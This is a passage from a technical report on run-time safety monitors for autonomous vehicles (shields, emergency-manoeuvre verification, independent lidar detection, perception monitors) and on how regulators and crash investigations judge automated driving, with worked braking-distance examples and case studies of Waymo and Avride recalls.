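A controller that has passed every test can still meet a situation on the road that nobody tested, so engineers often add a monitor that runs while the vehicle is driving. Usually, the learned controller proposes an action, a simpler program checks it, and a fallback such as braking takes over if the action fails the check. Engineers then need to verify only the checker and the fallback, which can be much smaller than the controller. The run-time checks that removed the crashes in the highway proof study worked this way.

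The design guarantees safety only if the checker detects the hazard and switches to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent a collision. In the running example, braking at 6 m/s² requires a gap of at least 75 m, even if the brakes act at once. A checker that runs once a second lets the vehicle travel 30 m between checks, so it has to switch at any gap below 105 m. If it didn't switch at 100 m, the gap would be 70 m by the next check, which is too short to stop in.

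### Shields

A shield blocks or replaces an unsafe action before the vehicle carries it out. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes post-shields, which replace an unsafe action after the controller has chosen it, from pre-shields, which give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from.

A program can find the safe actions by working backwards from the collision states, as in backward reachability, while assuming that other vehicles do whatever is most dangerous. If those vehicles cannot force a collision from a given state, the controller has at least one action that leads to another such state, so it always has a safe action available. Könighofer and colleagues stress that this guarantee applies only to the model, and that a shield cannot prevent an accident caused by something the model leaves out.

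Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, built a post-shield for the ABZ 2025 highway case study. At each decision it calculates the RSS safe distance and slows the vehicle if the gap is smaller. They tested it on ordinary controllers, which were penalized for collisions in training, and on adversarial ones, which were rewarded for them.

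The vehicle crashed in 210 of 400 runs without a shield and in 1 of 800 with one. However, the adversarial controllers caused 200 of the 210 crashes. The ordinary controllers crashed in 10 of 200 runs without a shield and in none of 400 with one.

The cost in distance depended on the rule. These are the results for the ordinary controllers at one decision a second, in runs of up to 100 seconds:

| Road and shield | Average distance | Decisions changed | Crashes in 50 runs |
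|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, no shield | 0.97 km | – | 0 |
| One lane, RSS distance | 0.89 km | 21% | 0 |
| One lane, worst-case distance | 0.08 km | 15% | 0 |
| One lane, RSS distance, speeds up when clear | 1.44 km | 40% | 0 |
| Three lanes, no shield | 1.97 km | – | 4 |
| Three lanes, as above, also keeps right | 2.01 km | 49% | 0 |

The plain RSS rule reduced the distance travelled by 8 per cent, or by about 1 per cent at two decisions a second. The worst-case rule always assumed that the ego vehicle was at top speed and the car ahead was stationary. It slowed the vehicle until no car ahead was in view. The shield was then inactive, and the controller stopped the vehicle by itself. The shields that increased the distance did so by overriding a slow controller, so those figures don't show that safety checks can be added without losing distance.

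Bombarda and colleagues also proved that their single-lane shield follows its own rules, such as always commanding the car to slow down when the gap is too small. The proof doesn't show that the rules prevent every collision. The three-lane version treats the lane to the right as free if it contains no car ahead, so it could move the vehicle into the path of a faster car coming from behind.

The shield that Tran and colleagues present in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* leaves more of the decision to the controller. The controller ranks its possible actions, and the shield checks them in order. For each action, the shield searches a model of the traffic for a case in which the time to collision falls below 2 s. The vehicle carries out the first action for which the search finds no such case. In tests on simulated one-lane and three-lane highways, the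 shield prevented collisions, and Tran and colleagues describe the loss of driving efficiency as minor.

To keep the search fast, the shield looks ahead only as far as the next check, which may not be far enough. Suppose it checks once a second and the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, 95 m from a stationary car. If the vehicle keeps its speed, the gap after one second is 65 m and the time to collision is still 2.2 s, so the action passes. But the vehicle now needs 75 m to stop, and even if it brakes at once it hits the car at 39 km/h. Tests in which all traffic moves in the same direction at similar speeds would rarely reveal this problem. A shield can avoid it by approving an action only if a safe one will still be available afterwards.

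### Keeping an emergency manoeuvre ready

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, meet that condition by verifying an emergency manoeuvre along with every plan. The manoeuvre brings the vehicle to a safe state, such as a standstill. Their software computes all the positions that other road users could reach within the traffic rules and the limits of physics, then checks that neither the start of the planned path nor the manoeuvre overlaps with them. If both pass, the vehicle starts along the path. If the next plan fails its check, the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre it has already verified.

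A slow check is less dangerous in this design because the vehicle has a safe manoeuvre to carry out if no new result arrives in time, but it may brake unnecessarily if that happens often. According to Pek, one shortcoming of earlier online verification was that it could not keep up with planners that replan 20 or more times a second.

Pek and colleagues call their guarantee legal safety, meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. A driver who breaks the rules could still hit the vehicle. In TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, co-author Matthias Althoff says the software caused no loss of driving performance in simulations of everyday traffic.

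Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, applied the idea to learned controllers that can change lane left or right or stay in lane. For each option, a pre-shield plans up to 2.7 s of movement, adds full braking at the end, and blocks the option if the vehicle might then hit another car. If no option is left, a verified cruise control takes over. The controllers caused no collisions in training or testing on recorded German motorway traffic.

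Reachability analysis covers more kinds of manoeuvre than a following-distance rule, but it depends just as much on its assumptions about the vehicle. Krasowski and colleagues assume a maximum braking rate of 11.5 m/s², at which a vehicle stops from 30 m/s (108 km/h) in 39 m. A vehicle that could brake at only 6 m/s², as in the running example, would still be travelling at 75 km/h after 39 m.

### A second detector

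Shields and reachability analysis both start from a list of other vehicles, so neither can protect against a car missing from that list. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a second detector simple enough to analyse.

The second detector uses lidar and no neural network. Laser points on a flat road lie almost level with each other, while those on the back of a car lie one above another. The program calculates the slope between neighbouring points and marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. It doesn't classify what it finds, so it can detect an overturned trailer without having a class for one. The vehicle brakes if the learned detector has missed an obstacle that could collide with the vehicle within its stopping time.

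From the geometry, Bansal and colleagues calculate how far away the program is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height. If that distance, less a safety margin, is $D$, the vehicle can always stop for a stationary obstacle at speeds up to:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

Here $a$ is the braking rate and $L$ the longest computing delay. With braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s, they get a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for the back of a saloon car. This corresponds to a $D$ of about 21 m. The simulated lidar has a range of 100 m, but its 32 lasers are too widely spaced to guarantee detection beyond $D$. With the running example's reaction time and braking, the limit would be 47 km/h. The proof therefore doesn't cover the stationary car on the motorway, though the detector might well find it in time.

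The proof also assumes that every laser pulse that meets an obstacle returns a signal. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that lidar range falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. Their speed limit would then be about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog.

They also tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. In 7,565 cases, an obstacle posed a risk of collision, and an automatic comparison flagged 163 of these as missed. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the program had split in two, leaving no real misses. The result is encouraging, but many of the cases are successive views of the same obstacles.

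In simulation, the obstacle was removed from the learned detector's output. Below 17.71 m/s, the vehicle avoided a collision in every case where braking from the start of the run would have avoided one. Above that speed, it crashed more often than it would have by braking from the start.

The second detector does not help a controller that detects a car and hits it anyway, which was the more common failure in the simulated crash tests of end-to-end controllers. Once the car is on the learned detector's list, the safety software withdraws its braking command, even if a collision follows. Comparing the two detectors also requires a list of objects from the controller, which some end-to-end controllers don't produce. Engineers could instead pass the second detector's output to a shield that checks every action, but that detector's false detections would then affect the vehicle more often.

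### Monitors for perception failures

Other monitors look for errors in the perception software's output. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) checks the object list for missed detections, and *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) looks for speed and position errors large enough to be dangerous.

Braking for every perception error would make the vehicle stop even for a missed parked car far from its path. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a network called SPARQ to judge whether a missed vehicle makes the current plan dangerous (*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*). To create training data, they removed a vehicle from a recorded scene, had a planner plan without it, and scored the plans with the vehicle put back. If SPARQ judges a plan dangerous,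 it selects a safer one. It can assess about 256 plans in 24 ms.

The researchers report a false-positive rate of 8.1 per cent and a false-negative rate of 8.5 per cent. They compared SPARQ with three methods based on reachability:

| Method | Dangerous plans detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92% | 72% |
| Missed car may do anything, at constant speed | 92% | 35% |
| Missed car may do anything, at any acceleration | 99% | 30% |
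| Both vehicles steer towards a collision | 94% | 23% |

The second and third methods raise an alarm if the plan crosses any place the missed car could reach, even if the two vehicles would be there at different times. In two examples from Chakraborty and colleagues, the only plan that raised no alarm was a complete stop. SPARQ avoids many of these false alarms, but it misses 8 per cent of the dangerous plans, and because it is a neural network, there is no proof that it will detect any particular one.

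The tests also gave SPARQ the missed car's position and speed, which another monitor would have to supply on the road. If that monitor reported 90 per cent of missed cars, and its misses were unrelated to SPARQ's, the two together would detect about 83 per cent of the dangerous plans.

Farn Wang (2025) reports that a more recent monitor, FAME, detected 93.5 per cent of critical safety violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed in a vehicle perception system. This figure is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that always raised an alarm would detect 100 per cent.

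*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) corrects the perceived state instead of raising an alarm. It uses a perception contract in reverse to work out which true states could have produced the network's estimate. The controllers were safe in all 54 simulated scenarios when given true positions, but in only 9 when they used the learned perception. The correction kept those 9 safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe. In the remaining 12, the perception error was outside the contract, so the safety proof didn't apply.

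### When the checker makes the same mistake

The main objection to these monitors is that a monitor using the controller's own perception will allow the controller's mistakes, such as accelerating towards a car that is missing from the list of detected vehicles. Most of the highway results provide little evidence about this problem, because the simulator gives both the controller and the shield the vehicles' true positions.

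The one crash with Bombarda and colleagues' shield is an exception. The simulator listed only the four nearest vehicles ahead, and cars in other lanes filled the list, so the car ahead in the ego vehicle's own lane appeared only after the ego vehicle had overtaken one of them. With one decision a second, the shield responded too late. With two, there were no crashes in 100 runs of the same set-up, which supports an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the crash rate. The faster decisions gave the shield more time to respond, but the car was still missing from the list at first.

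A monitor with its own sensor helps only to the extent that its failures are independent of the controller's. Suppose the controller misses a dangerous obstacle in one encounter in 10,000, and the monitor misses one in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated, both fail in one encounter in ten million. But if a tenth of the controller's misses happen in fog that also blinds the monitor, both fail in about one in 100,000.

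The checker also takes time. Bombarda and colleagues' shield added up to about 30 ms per decision. In the running example, where the vehicle has no distance to spare, a 30 ms delay means hitting the car at 12 km/h. The simulator waits for each decision, so the crash counts don't include the effect of this delay. A shield like Tran and colleagues', which tries actions in order, takes longest when it rejects several, and this is likely to be when the vehicle most needs a quick response.

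Engineers can allow for a known delay by adding it to the response time in the safe-distance formula. At 30 m/s, a 30 ms delay adds about 0.9 m to the safe distance. They can also set a deadline after which the fallback takes over. The simple lidar detector and its fault checks together took at most 48 ms, compared with 132 ms for the learned perception software. Correcting the 10 ms in the speed-limit calculation to 48 ms lowers the limit only from 64 to 63 km/h.

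### The price of caution

A checker can also assume that any space the sensors don't cover is occupied. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a planner that does this after a sensor failure by placing imaginary obstacles in the blind area.

The same assumption could prevent the crash in the running example, but the ego vehicle would have to stay far behind the van or slow down considerably. Bansal and colleagues argue that a vehicle need not detect what is behind an obstacle if it can avoid the obstacle itself. This is true of a wall, which stays in place, but the van moves aside and exposes whatever is in front of it. To be sure of stopping for a car that the van might be hiding, the ego vehicle would have to stay about 90 m behind the van at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and other drivers would often move into the gap. If it followed at 40 m, it could travel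 no faster than 69 km/h.

False alarms can cause rear-end collisions. Suppose a car is following the ego vehicle 20 m behind, both at 30 m/s, and its driver takes one second to react. If the ego vehicle brakes to a stop for an obstacle that isn't there, and both cars brake equally hard, they will collide because the driver behind needs a gap of 30 m to stop in time. Under legal safety, the ego vehicle would not be at fault if the other driver was following too closely. Rear-end collisions also became more common in simulation when Hiratsuka and colleagues added their emergency brake, although human drivers might have avoided some of them.

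Bansal and colleagues found that their system braked only a little more than the ordinary driving software, but they report this comparison for a single scenario that began at 1 m/s. Their proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the road, but not the later steps that remove false detections. Čaušević and co-authors proved that a method for preventing false alarms works in an abstract model, but the proof doesn't show how often false alarms would occur with real sensors.

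Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several detections in a row. If a checker runs ten times a second and is wrong once in 1,000 checks, it raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Requiring three detections in a row would make false alarms extremely rare if the errors were independent, but a reflection that causes one false detection will often cause the next. The two extra checks also delay braking by 0.2 s, which is enough to cause a collision in the running example.

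## What do regulators require, and what do road crashes show?

A requirement to brake "in time" needs a measurable standard, and regulators usually base theirs on human driving: if a competent, attentive driver would have avoided a collision, the controller should have avoided it too. Applying that standard requires assumptions about how quickly such a driver notices a hazard and how hard they then brake.

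### The UN's reference driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and where a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation provides two models of a competent and careful driver as guidance on what counts as preventable.

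In the first model, the driver takes 0.4 s to recognise a risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². When another car cuts in, the 0.4 s starts once that car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, because cars often wander that far without changing lane.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and a car doing 22 m/s starts to move into its lane. With a closing speed $c$, a delay $t_0$ of 1.15 s, a build-up time $T$ of 0.6 s and full braking $b$, the gap that the model driver needs when the clock starts is:

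$$d = c\,t_0 + \left(cT - \frac{bT^2}{6}\right) + \frac{(c - bT/2)^2}{2b}$$

The three terms are the distances closed before braking, while the braking builds up, and during full braking.

| Phase | Duration | Gap used | Closing speed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk | 0.4 s | 3.2 m | 8 m/s |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 6.0 m | 8 m/s |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 4.3 m | 5.7 m/s |
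| Full braking | 0.75 s | 2.2 m | 0 |
| Total | 2.5 s | 15.7 m | |

Under this model, the collision is preventable if the gap is at least 15.7 m when timing starts. With a gap of 15 m, the model driver would hit the other car at a relative speed of about 12 km/h, so that collision would not count against a controller under the regulation's guidance.

The regulation also has a binding rule for cut-ins, which applies if the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s. The controller must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds $c/(2 \times 6) + 0.35$ seconds when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² just prevents contact, and the 0.35 s allows for delay. In the example, the threshold is 1.02 s, or a gap of 8.1 m.

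The two thresholds apply at different moments. If the other car is 1.8 m wide, moves sideways at 1 m/s and starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, its wheel reaches the point where the binding rule applies about 0.8 s after the model driver's clock starts. The gap shrinks by 6.2 m in that time, so the rule's threshold corresponds to a starting gap of 14.3 m. For starting gaps between 14.3 and 15.7 m, the controller has to avoid a collision that the first model driver would not avoid.

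The second model driver has a reaction time of 0.75 s, prefers to brake at 4 m/s² and can brake at no more than 6 m/s², but starts to slow gently as soon as the following distance looks short. In the same cut-in, this driver would begin slowing if the other car were just over 100 m ahead. The first driver treats a cut-in as dangerous only when the time to collision is below 2 s, which here means a gap of less than 16 m.

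### The running example as a legal test

The regulation calls the motorway event a cut-out because the van leaves the lane and exposes the stationary car. If timing for the first model driver starts when the car comes into view 90 m ahead, the driver needs 103 m to stop and hits the car at 50 km/h. But the regulation starts timing when the van moves off its line, which may be before the car is visible. With a head start of 0.4 s, the driver needs 91 m to stop and hits the car at about 11 km/h.

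The controller in the running example stops in 90 m, slightly shorter than this driver's distance in both cases. The driver's distance depends heavily on when the reaction time is taken to begin, which an investigator has to judge from a recording.

The regulation has a stricter requirement for a stationary vehicle that is not hidden behind another vehicle. The system must be able to stop behind the stationary vehicle from any speed at which the system operates, and the manufacturer must set the top speed according to how far ahead the system can detect obstacles. With the running example's reaction time and braking, a vehicle travelling at 130 km/h needs a detection range of about 127 m.

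### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its software with NIEON (non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict), a model of a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The model's response time depends on how quickly evidence of a conflict builds up. For example, a driver who sees a car drift slowly towards a junction will take longer to realise that it isn't going to stop than one who sees it shoot out.

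In 2022, Waymo published simulations of 16 situations from real fatal crashes. It replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either its software or the model driver, which Waymo had also designed. The software avoided 12 of the 16 collisions, and the model driver avoided 10. A difference of two cases is too small to show that the software generally responds better, but the results suggest that it is at least comparable.

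### Is a human's reaction the right standard?

Courts and the public already understand a human reference, and a regulator can apply it to any controller without inspecting the neural network. It also excludes collisions that nobody could have avoided. An attentive model driver is a tougher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes distracted.

But a machine can react faster than a person, so a pass mark based on human performance may allow collisions that the machine should have avoided. The UN regulation acknowledges that an automated system could prevent some of the collisions the regulation classes as unpreventable. In the cut-in above, a controller with the running example's response needs only 9.3 m if it recognises the cut-in when timing starts for the model driver. It could respond 0.8 s later and still match the first model driver.

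The models are also only approximations of human driving. In simulations of real cut-in near-crashes, one of the UN's two models generally braked later than the drivers involved had. Good drivers also avoid many collisions before a reaction is needed, for example by slowing down beside a row of parked cars. Comparison with a model that starts from the controller's speed and position cannot show whether the controller takes such precautions.

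Finally, a reaction time doesn't show whether a controller makes mistakes that attentive people rarely make, such as losing track of a car in plain view. The human standard works as a minimum for collisions that develop suddenly. For the failures described in this report, regulators also need evidence about detection and the controller's choices.

### What evidence regulators ask for

Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer gives the approval authority documentation explaining how the system works and why it is safe, including when it misses an object or detects one that isn't there. The authority checks these claims by testing the system on a track and on public roads, and by spot-checking whether the manufacturer follows the processes it describes. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

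In June 2026, the UN forum on vehicle rules adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It centres on an audited system for managing safety within the company and on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. A companion technical regulation combines simulation, track tests and road tests with monitoring and reporting after deployment, according to the summary of its proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

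The regulation will be number 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation after formal notification, so it could not take effect before late December 2026. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning, not a "definitive validation" of the technology. The rules also require "credible" virtual testing, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. Simulators often give different results from each other, so showing that a simulation is credible may be one of the harder parts of a safety case.

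The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022 (Regulation 2022/1426). They too require a safety management system, tests, and reports from vehicles in service. They suggest a target of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the 3/n bound, showing from driving alone that vehicles meet this target would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need almost three years.

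Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the full approval scheme into force in 2027.

The United States regulates driving systems mainly after vehicles are on the road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) explains that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve new driving systems in advance, and that manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. Companies must report crashes under a standing order, and NHTSA can then investigate and seek a recall. In 2026, NHTSA moved to speed up exemptions from vehicle standards for automated vehicles. These exemptions affect which vehicles a company may put on the road and do not set how soon a vehicle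 must respond to a hazard.

None of these systems requires formal proof. A manufacturer could include one in a safety case, but a safety case can also rest on tests and engineering argument. Regulation 157 does not directly limit end-to-end latency, and the published summaries of the new UN rules mention no such limit. However, performance requirements imply a limit in particular scenarios. In the cut-in above, a controller that brakes at 6 m/s² must be braking fully within about 1.1 s of the start of the model driver's clock. An authority that tests only the outcome would not learn how close the controller came to that limit, or whether it would exceed it in heavier traffic.

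### Avride's lane changes

On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Avride, a company that runs some of its automated cars on Uber's ride-hailing platform. The opening document, *ODI Resume* (2026), cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one with an alleged minor injury. Videos show the cars changing lanes into or in front of nearby vehicles, failing to slow down for slow or stopped vehicles ahead, failing to avoid vehicles entering their lane, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the road.

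In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), attributes the defect to inaccurate sideways manoeuvres that the software could make "with high confidence". A monitor that relied on the controller's own confidence would therefore have helped little. The repair restricts sideways movement and blocks a lane change when the software identifies a possible conflict. Like a shield, it works only if the software has detected the other vehicle.

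Avride had finished installing that repair in April, before the inquiry opened. But the recall covers only sideways manoeuvres, and NHTSA's list also includes failures to slow for traffic ahead, as in the running example. The filing lists 21 incidents, compared with 16 crashes in the opening document. Neither document gives the number of miles driven, so we can't calculate a crash rate.

Every car had an operator in the driver's seat. According to the filing, the manoeuvres could leave this person too little time to intervene, and a rough calculation supports this. Two cars 1.8 m wide, centred in adjacent 3.5 m lanes, are 1.7 m apart. If one moves sideways at 1 m/s, they touch after 1.7 s. Under the UN's first model, an attentive driver would respond after about 1.5 s, only about 0.2 s before contact. Jones writes in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that only one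 of the crash reports mentions an operator trying to intervene.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h) before impact, and that its model driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

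If both braked at 8 m/s², the difference equals braking about a quarter of a second earlier. That is a plausible advantage for software, and it could greatly reduce the injury. It is still Waymo's own calculation, and it covers only how well the car reacted.

NHTSA is asking instead whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the time of day, the other children and the double-parked vehicles. The model driver in Waymo's comparison was also doing 17 mph. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needed less than half a metre more to stop. If it had approached at 15 mph and started braking at the same point, it would have stopped in time. A driver who slowed down near the school might have avoided the child despite reacting later than the software. Waymo's comparison and NHTSA's concern can both be justified.

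### The school-bus repair

Drivers in US states must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and loading or unloading children. On an undivided road, this usually applies to traffic in both directions. In 2025, school districts recorded Waymo cars illegally passing such buses 19 times in Austin and six times in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a district letter that NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes.

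Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes vehicles that stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then set off again too early. According to the filing, as quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software could determine that the car was in the bus's way and should move on. Detection of the bus was often broadly correct, but the cars took the wrong action because of a rule meant to make them drive considerately.

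Waymo finished updating the software on about 3,000 vehicles by 17 November 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Removing the rule about obstructing buses would not have prevented this, so an investigator who counted only illegal passes might mistakenly treat this one as evidence that the repair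 had failed.

Waymo told Reuters that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and not every violation leads to a citation. The number of stopped school buses the cars met would be more informative. Even if they had met 300 and illegally passed none, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 1 per cent.

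### Good averages and repeatable failures

These failures come from a company whose overall crash record looks good. Waymo says its cars have 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR notes that analyses by two independent publications support the claim that the cars are safer.

A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025) compares 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with human driving. It reports 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. The researchers work for Waymo, and the result depends on how they estimate the human crash rate on the same kinds of road. Differences this large are hard to explain by the method of estimation alone, although the serious-injury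 figure is based on few crashes.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Even if Waymo had driven its 200 million miles without a death, the 3/n bound would show only that its rate was below 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit higher than the average of about 1.2 for all US driving.

A low average crash rate can hide a failure that happens every time a particular scenario occurs. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance and a robotaxi fleet has 10. Over that distance, the fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses and illegally drives past all of them, and one of its 10 crashes is a pass that injures a child. The fleet has 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human drivers would, but the crash rate does not include the other 999 illegal passes.

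Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so if one misjudges a school bus, the others will tend to repeat the mistake, whereas a human driver who does so is only one among millions. NHTSA opened its first school-bus inquiry based on a single report. Waymo's fleet was then covering about two million miles a week, and the agency concluded that similar incidents had probably already happened.

Other recent cases involve specific conditions. NHTSA (2026) reported that Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems in 2026 because its cars could slow down but still drive into standing water on faster roads. Another recall addressed cars that could enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed, according to NHTSA. Waymo restricted motorway driving while it worked on a repair. NHTSA has also upgraded an inquiry into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which a human must supervise, detects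 and responds properly to reduced visibility. NHTSA's closing document for the first stage of the inquiry lists nine incidents, including one death.

To find such failures, a regulator needs to know how often the vehicles meet each dangerous scenario and how often they crash. Crash reports alone don't provide the first figure, but companies could, because their vehicles record every stopped bus and every car that cuts in, including encounters that end safely.
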